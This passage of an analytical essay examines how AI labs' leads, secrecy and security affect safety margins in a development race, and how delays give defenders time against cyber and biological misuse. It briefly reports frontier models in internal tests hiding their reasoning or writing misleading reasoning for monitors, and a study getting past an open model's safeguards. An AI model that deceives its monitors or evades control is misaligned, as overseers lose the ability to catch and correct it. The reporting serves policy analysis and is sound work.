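and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e) × s. Overtaking isn't worth the risk as long as s − Δ is no larger than (1 − e) × s, so the leader can afford a safety level of

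s = Δ ÷ e

up to the maximum of 1. For example, a leader with a capability of 1.5 facing a bitter rival (e = 1) with 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%. If the rival steals methods that raise its capability to 1.2, the leader's safety level falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. This supports Aschenbrenner's claim, since halving the lead halves the leader's safety.

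We can convert this into months by assuming how long complete safety takes. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), gives the example of a safety mechanism that needs six months of work after the rest of the AI is finished. Between bitter rivals, a two-month lead would then leave a 67% chance of disaster, a four-month lead 33%, and a lead of six months or more none. But if complete safety took five years, even a six-month lead would leave a 90% chance of disaster, and each further month would lower it by less than two percentage points.

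These numbers suggest that security which protects a few months of lead is most valuable when the safety work would take slightly longer than the lead, but nobody knows whether that is the case. The numbers aren't forecasts, partly because an AI built with no precautions always causes a disaster in the model.

The next table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to other situations. It sets µ to 2, so the largest possible difference in capability counts twice as much as skipping every precaution.

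| Situation | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability, even its own | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer or leaves its safety unchanged. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, except when capability matters far more to winning than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own strength. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has many rivals.

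Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know about their capabilities. If two teams know nothing about them, each has an even chance of winning, and cutting corners on safety would risk a disaster for a small improvement in its odds. Teams have much more to gain from cutting corners when they know they are close.

### Hiding methods and hiding progress

Hiding methods and hiding progress affect this race differently, though labs often talk about secrecy as a single policy. Hiding methods keeps the lead, Δ, large by stopping rivals from getting closer, while hiding progress stops them from knowing how large it is. For instance, OpenAI published loss data that revealed its progress but not its methods.

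Hiding progress can make a race more or less safe. Suppose a leader has a capability of 1.5 and a bitter rival, and each team knows only its own capability. The formula for this case gives the leader a safety level of 0.75 whatever the rival's strength. If the rival's capability is only 0.1, the leader accepts a needless 25% chance of disaster, because it could have been completely safe and still won. If the rival's capability is 1.4, secrecy reduces the chance of disaster to 25%, from the 90% it would have been had both teams known how close they were.

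Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed one assumption and got a less gloomy result about openness. In their version the higher score doesn't always win, because research involves luck. If the leader's score is higher by d, its chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × d))

where m measures how decisive the race is. With a score advantage of 0.1, the leader wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 88% if m is 20. When m is low, cutting corners hardly improves a team's chances, so even teams that know they are close stay careful.

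In one set of simulations with high enmity, hiding progress was more dangerous than revealing it until m reached about 6, and less dangerous above that. In *Information in risky technology races*, a plain summary of the same work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager suggest that this kind of uncertainty explains why AI labs have published results about their capabilities and still invested in safety. They also warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including theirs.

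Their historical examples include the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of producing missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States rushed to catch up. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Better information might have prevented some of that rush. But information can also intensify a race, as the launch of Sputnik did by showing the Americans that a race they had not prioritised was close. These cases illustrate the model well but don't test it, since nobody can measure how decisive either race was.

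It isn't clear which case fits AI. The lead has changed hands often among the American labs, which suggests that luck plays a large part. But Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when a new technology improves on an existing one, and when the participants expect quick progress. Both seem true of AI now, and automated research could make a small advantage still more decisive.

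The models support protecting methods more clearly than they support hiding progress. A lab that is far ahead might make the race safer by proving its lead, as long as the proof doesn't reveal its methods. A lab that is only slightly ahead in a decisive race has a better safety argument for saying nothing. Monitoring staff and restricting documents hide both methods and progress, so a lab that wants rivals to know its progress has to publish it.

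### The nearest rival sets the margin

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second-ranked team, which for an American lab is usually another American lab. Keeping Chinese spies out doesn't slow that competitor, so a lab that does this alone adds little to its safety margin.

Security could add much more time for safety work if the American labs slowed down together, because their margin would then be their lead over foreign rivals. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed industry-wide limits on AI development. If the American labs agreed to such limits while Chinese labs were seven months behind, they could use all seven months for safety work. But if a Chinese lab stole the best model's weights on the first day, that margin would disappear. A steady leak of methods that shortened the lag to five months would take away two of those months. Protecting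 weights is therefore more important than protecting methods on this measure too, although a thief short of chips might soon fall behind again.

A theft that a lab fails to notice could be worse than one it knows about. The lab might spend months on safety work, believing nobody is close, while the thief skips that work and overtakes it. A lab that plans to use its lead for safety work should therefore spend some of its security budget on detecting thefts, even if it can't prevent them all.

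A longer lead can also make the follower more reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, concludes that a follower won't use a dangerous technology before catching up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the follower isn't very capable. In those cases, keeping it behind reduces the risk. But Emery-Xu and colleagues describe work by Stafford and colleagues in which a larger gap increases the risk when the rivals are very hostile. A state that expects to lose to a bitter enemy may deploy whatever it has. The simpler model can't produce this effect because in it only the winner's AI can cause a disaster.

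### Whether a lab would spend its lead

The leader in these models becomes careful almost automatically, because it has no other use for spare time and gains nothing by winning earlier or by a larger margin. A real company can use that time to sell its model, raise money or get further ahead. It also doesn't know its own safety level, s. Bostrom thinks developers can more easily fool themselves about an AI's safety than about its capabilities, because they get more objective feedback on capabilities.

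Greenblatt, in *Plans A, B, C, and D for Misalignment Risk* (2025), sorts plans by how much will there is to address the risk that AI systems pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Plan A relies on an international agreement that lets the world spread the most dangerous period of development over about ten years. In Plan B, the US government treats extending the American lead as a top national security priority, and developers can use one to three years of that lead for safety. In Plan C, only the leading company is willing to act, and its lead is about two to nine months. In Plan D, the company's leadership isn't prepared to give up much of its lead, and a small group of concerned employees does what it can.

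Greenblatt measures the lead in Plan C against companies that are less willing to spend time on safety. This partly answers the problem of the nearest rival, because a lab doesn't have to stay ahead of a competitor that would be equally careful. But calculating a lab's safety margin then requires judging how each competitor would behave if it took the lead, as well as comparing benchmark scores.

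The same security measure is worth very different amounts under these plans. Preventing a theft that would shorten the lead by two months might save a quarter or more of the time available in Plan C. In Plan D it might save almost no safety time, because the company would use the two months for something else. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, which describes a technical plan for the Plan C case, starts from the assumption that a responsible company is ahead and would slow down for several months. That assumption is reasonable for planning, but whether the leader would slow down is the most important question here.

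Recent reporting gives some evidence about how willing the labs are to be careful. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control. Some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others thought the companies should stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

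An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. Anthropic gave up some of its lead by doing so, though it used the time to protect the model, not necessarily to make it behave well.

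Mills also reported a debate about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A lab that withholds a model from customers can still use it to build the next one, so its lead may be growing while the public thinks it is being cautious. Anthropic's spokesperson also said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. A better sign that a lab is using its lead to be careful would be a delay in training a stronger model, or in using one for research, until the safety work was finished.

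The sources were unnamed, and their fears are better evidence of what staff believe than of what executives will do. Both companies say they might accept some delay, but neither has publicly committed to a specific number of months. It would therefore be unwise to count all of a longer lead as a safety benefit. If there is a 50% chance that a lab would use extra time for safety, two months of protected lead give an expected one month of safety work.

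### How rivals may respond to a long, secret lead

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect any state's aggressive attempt to dominate AI to provoke preventive sabotage by rivals. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* explains that rivals would act even if they thought the project might fail, because the leading state could threaten their security with a superintelligent system it controlled, and a system it lost control of could threaten everyone. A rival might be able to stop the project just by threatening cyberattacks on it.

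The risk of sabotage makes a long lead less safe than it looks in the race models. A leader might secure a two-year margin against theft and then lose part of it to an attack on its data centres. Some defences, such as isolated networks, help against both theft and sabotage. Others, such as limits on outgoing data that stop anyone copying the weights, would do nothing against an attack on the power supply.

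Secrecy could make sabotage harder, because an attacker has to know what to hit, but it could also make sabotage more likely, because a rival that can't see the project may assume the worst. If the leader is spending its lead on safety, it has good reason to let rivals verify this. A rival might still attack, since a project that succeeded safely would also threaten it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to critics of AI deterrence by arguing that capable nations would probably threaten sabotage if a project seemed to endanger their survival. They see stabilising measures as necessary to manage that impulse.

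An ordinary commercial lead is unlikely to provoke sabotage, but it might if automated research greatly enlarged it. That is also when a leader would most want a safety margin, so it has to consider the length of its lead and the risk of sabotage together.

Secrecy can also concentrate power. If only one lab knows how to build the most capable systems, a few people may decide how everyone else lives with them. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, defended its original openness in 2015 by arguing that no small group could have an AI superpower if everyone had AI. Bostrom agrees that openness makes such a monopoly less likely, but points out that it also makes the race closer and takes away the leader's option of pausing. Openness can't easily prevent a monopoly and preserve that option, because a leader can stop for six months only if nobody else can quickly replace it.

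Openness can favour either the powerful or the weak, depending on whether chips or ideas are scarce. If everyone has the same methods, the advantage goes to whoever has the most chips, usually large companies and governments. But if chips are plentiful and only one idea is missing, open research could let a small group add that idea and win. With chips scarce, as they are in China, the advantage of having more chips seems more important today.

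Secrecy may also increase enmity, which would cancel some of the safety it provides. In the formula s = Δ ÷ e, a lab that doubles its lead by keeping secrets gains no safety if its rivals become twice as hostile. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can interfere with building trust. Labs can reduce enmity without revealing their methods, for instance by holding shares in each other or credibly promising to share the benefits of advanced AI, both of which Bostrom suggests.

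A lab or country that keeps its discoveries secret can also bargain with them. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the international nuclear agency, describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The leader could not make that trade if the laggard had already stolen the discoveries.

### Sharing safety work while protecting capability methods

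A leader's caution protects people only from the leader's own system. A rival four months behind will build something similar four months later, perhaps with fewer precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that risk rises when the loser of a race can also cause a disaster, because each side then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. This gives a leader a reason to publish its safety methods even if it keeps everything else secret.

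Publishing safety research could help as much as a longer lead. If shared research cut the time needed for complete safety from six months to three, a lab with a three-month lead could do all the necessary work. Without that research, the lab would need a lead three months longer, which few security programmes could guarantee. Bostrom considers openness about safety techniques clearly good, provided it doesn't reveal too much about other things. Outsiders working on safety may be less prone to a project's groupthink, and they have fewer selfish reasons to work on capabilities instead.

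It is less clear how well labs can separate the two kinds of knowledge. Shlegeris thinks most of what is known about misalignment doesn't depend on details such as a model's architecture or exact training settings, so a lab could keep those secret without depriving outside safety researchers of much. But outsiders know little about how labs shape a model's character, or how they combine safety training with the reinforcement learning that makes it more capable. Shlegeris considers this the most important information insiders have, and a competitor would want some of it.

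Reasoning models are a difficult case. The way a lab trains a model to reason is commercially valuable because it affects how strong the model is. It can also affect whether the model's written reasoning reflects what it is actually doing, which matters to anyone who relies on that reasoning to catch misbehaviour. Similarly, labs use reinforcement learning from human feedback, RAND's example of an insight worth stealing, both to make models more useful and to teach them to refuse dangerous requests.

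Tests for dangerous behaviour and descriptions of what went wrong are probably easier to share. A lab can report that a model cheated on its tests without publishing the model's training settings. The report may still give a competitor a hint about the kind of training involved, but a hint usually saves less time than working code.

Withholding safety information is likely to become more harmful. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and during that time outside researchers did not know how capable it was. Labs now release models sooner, but Shlegeris thinks that could change if automated research puts one lab clearly ahead. Outsiders might then learn of a dangerous capability only after the lab had made irreversible decisions. The race models leave out this harm because they contain no outsiders. Their results favour hiding progress in a decisive race,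 though that progress is what regulators and independent researchers would most need to see.

Labs can reduce this conflict by showing sensitive information to a few outsiders without publishing it. California's SB 53 requires reports to the state's emergency services office every three months on the risks of models that companies use internally. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data under a similar arrangement, and the public saw only part of the evidence. This lets somebody outside the company challenge its judgement, but everyone else must trust a reviewer whose evidence they can't check, and each reviewer is another person a spy could steal from.

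Compartments can cause the same problem inside a lab. A safety researcher who isn't allowed to see the training recipe might never learn that it rewards a model for hiding its mistakes. The lab could clear a few safety researchers to enter every compartment, but a spy who recruited one of them would get access to nearly everything. The lab would have to vet and monitor those researchers more closely than almost anyone else, while still giving them enough freedom to report bad news.

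## What a few months of delay give to those who defend against misuse

A lab's lead also gives time to people outside it. Once a few labs have a model that can break into computer networks, hospitals and software companies know roughly what criminals will be able to do when similar models become widely available. Toner's 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* calls the time before that happens an "adaptation buffer". The buffer helps only if people use it to prepare. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) expect such preparation to matter more as the number of advanced AI developers grows, because limiting the spread of an ability becomes harder.

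### Why dangerous abilities spread

Governments can realistically limit who trains the best models, because training them takes enormous computing clusters. But Toner points out that someone who wants to hack a power grid needs only a model that is good enough for the job, and such models get cheaper every year. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

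Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the same process with a simple model:

performance = f(g(money))

Better chips increase the amount of computation that a sum of money buys, and better methods increase the performance that a developer can get from that computation. A given level of performance therefore costs less over time, which lets more people reach it. For example, training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A given budget also buys more performance, so the biggest spenders stay ahead and usually discover a dangerous ability first.

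How long defenders have to prepare for misuse of a new closed model depends much more on what open-weight developers publish than on the cost of training. Criminals only have to wait until somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model. The best open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026, according to Epoch AI. If a model costs $100 million to train and the cost falls by a factor of four each year, as Ord estimated, a group with $1 million would have to wait about 3.3 years to train its own.

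Toner counts the buffer from when people can clearly see an ability coming, so better forecasts lengthen it too. Meserole (2026), who heads an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, told Congress in *The AI Security Landscape* that the hacking skills of that spring's models continued a trend nearly two years old. By summer 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent had already found about 20 unknown flaws in widely used software. But the British government's AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, counted the same models among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. Even if the size of the jump was a surprise, the direction was clear enough in 2025 for defenders to have started preparing.

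### How a theft shortens the buffer

If a free model of equal ability will arrive in four months, even perfect weight security can keep that ability from criminals for only four months. After that, they have no reason to steal the original model. The free model may also be cheaper to run. At list prices, one of AISI's long simulated network attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2.

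This ceiling applies to each model separately. A lab that protects every new model keeps criminals about four months behind indefinitely, which gives defenders that much time to prepare for each new ability. The ceiling may be somewhat higher for hacking, since Barry found a longer lag there than in general ability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

The table shows how various losses would affect a four-month buffer. It uses the earlier theft model's assumptions that secrets account for half of a lab's progress and that a rival needs three months to use them.

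| What happens | When criminals get the ability |
|---|---|
| Nobody steals anything | After 4 months, from a free model |
| The weights leak publicly after one month | After 1 month, if they have the hardware |
| A state steals the weights and keeps them to itself | After 4 months |
| The leading open-weight developer steals the methods | After about 3.5 months |
| A rival steals the methods but keeps its own model closed | After 4 months |

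Defenders lose three of their four months if the weights leak publicly, and about two weeks if the methods are stolen. They would lose six weeks if the open-weight developer needed only one month to use the methods. If a state steals the weights and keeps them to itself, defenders still have the full four months to prepare for criminals, although the state could carry out its own attacks.

Some secrets could end the buffer much faster than the table suggests. Toner worries that a new technique might suddenly make widely available models much better at hacking. If a thief stole such a technique from a lab and published it, criminals could apply it to a free model without waiting for anyone to train a new one. A lab that wants to prevent misuse should guard such techniques about as carefully as its weights.

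Distillation can shorten the delay without any theft. Meserole warned that distilled models acquire abilities without the safeguards, and that releasing these models openly then makes those abilities available to everyone.

### What defenders did with the Mythos delay

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because it was so good at hacking. The company gave access to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software before attackers could exploit them. The table shows how long similar models took to appear.

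| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 0 |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | 16 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards | 63 |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 | 129 |
| About 28 August | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights | 143 |

Glasswing's members used the time to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis published by Anthropic. Axios reported in *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) that Anthropic's previous public model had found about 500 in open-source software. However, finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a fix and users install it, so the number found overstates how much safer the software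 became.

Anthropic's lead over its closest rival was very short. Axios reported that OpenAI was already finishing a similar model on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 then passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics cited such results as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger.

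For misuse, the buffer lasts until somebody offers these hacking abilities without effective safeguards. GPT-5.5 didn't end it, because OpenAI kept the model's weights closed and gave only vetted users unrestricted access to its hacking abilities. Fable 5 didn't end it either, because it passes risky requests to a weaker model, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains.

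Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model in July, completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models had managed six or seven, according to UK AISI / CAISI. GLM-5.3 came much closer to the closed models. Z.ai thought it dangerous enough to hold back the weights for two weeks of safety testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then released them under a permissive licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Fasano and colleagues used simple methods to get past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in making this sound alarming, but Z.ai's delay suggests the concern was genuine.

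The public buffer therefore lasted a little under five months, close to what we would expect from the average lag. It lasted about six if we count from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff first had the model. It may not have ended completely in August, because Barry's estimate suggests that GLM-5.3 was still somewhat weaker than the best closed models of the spring.

It's hard to say whether those months prevented a disaster. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his claim from a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been open-weight in April. He thought there would have been more attacks but no sudden change in the level of risk. His evidence was that little had visibly changed more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights.

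However, attackers who got GLM-5.3 in late August faced software that defenders had been repairing since April. The quiet weeks that followed could mean the delay was unnecessary or that it worked. Attackers may also have needed more than a month to turn a new model into successful operations. After a wave of serious flaws became known in October, Lambert still largely stood by his claim, but he was nervous about it and no longer sure "fine" was the right word.

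Many of the organisations most at risk had little chance to benefit from the early access. Meserole singled out small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government, which often have outdated systems and few security staff. One critic of open release told The Next Web (*Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*) that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Open-weight models can help such organisations defend themselves. The same article reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. But a small utility's bigger problem is probably finding someone to install the fixes.

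### Finding the flaws first in the PHP case

An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had found with the help of OpenAI and Google models. Lambert lists the episode, known as PHP2Shell, among the disclosures that led people to call the month "Black October".

The fixes came out on 21 October, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Nine days later, Lambert wrote that the chaos some people had predicted from models like Mythos had so far affected only those running large digital products, though he warned that this could change. Emergency security teams were reportedly strained, which he took as a sign that the system was working.

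Defenders found these flaws first, which is what early access to good models is supposed to achieve. Website owners then had to install the fixes before attackers could exploit the flaws. The description of the flaws needed protection most, and a lab's weight security does nothing to keep it secret. Weight security also does little to protect a website whose owner takes six months to install an update.

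Publishing a fix can help attackers, because it shows them what was wrong. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could reliably use published fixes for the Firefox browser to attack versions that users had not yet updated. Withholding a strong model is therefore more useful than the number of flaws found would suggest, since attackers without one need longer to exploit each fix. Defenders could also gain a lot by getting fixes to users faster. If updates that used to take a month arrived within a day, attackers would have far less time to exploit the flaws, whatever model they had.

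### Vaccines take longer than patches

How much a delay helps depends on how long the defence takes. If defenders start when the ability first appears, the time during which criminals have it and the defence isn't ready is

exposed time = time defenders need − length of the buffer

If defenders need five months to repair the most important software, a four-month buffer cuts the time they are exposed to one month. If they need 24 months to prepare for a biological attack, the same buffer cuts it only to 20. Those four months are still worth having, especially if an attack could kill millions of people.

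Biological defences can easily take months to develop. Even the first widely used Covid-19 vaccines, which were developed exceptionally fast, became available about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and most people waited until 2021 or later for a dose. Each software fix helps on its own, but an unfinished vaccine protects nobody. Developers also can't start on a vaccine for a new virus until they know what the virus is, so they can't simply use the delay to get one ready.

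Defenders can use the delay for more general preparations. Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks and developing drugs that work against many viruses. She offers these as examples and says she is not an expert in biosecurity. A government could probably improve its screening and stockpiles within months, but new drugs usually take years, so it has to start on them well before a lab announces a dangerous model. In 2025, Toner thought AI was already close enough to helping novices make known pathogens that these preparations should begin.

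Having a better model than the attacker may also help less in biology. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable model for predicting proteins might not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a somewhat weaker one. Some dangerous biological tools might come from outside the leading labs, in which case those labs' security would give defenders no extra time. An early version of the protein predictor AlphaFold took about a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-3, so a much smaller developer could build something like it.

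For abilities that strongly favour attackers, Pilz and colleagues want governments to prepare ways of restricting their spread early. Toner doubts that such restrictions can last, because they have to become more invasive as the ability gets cheaper, but she supports delaying open releases to give defenders more time. A leading lab can't delay another developer's open release by securing its own weights. If an open-weight developer trains a model with the same biological abilities four months later, defenders will depend on that developer to leave out the dangerous material or withhold the weights.
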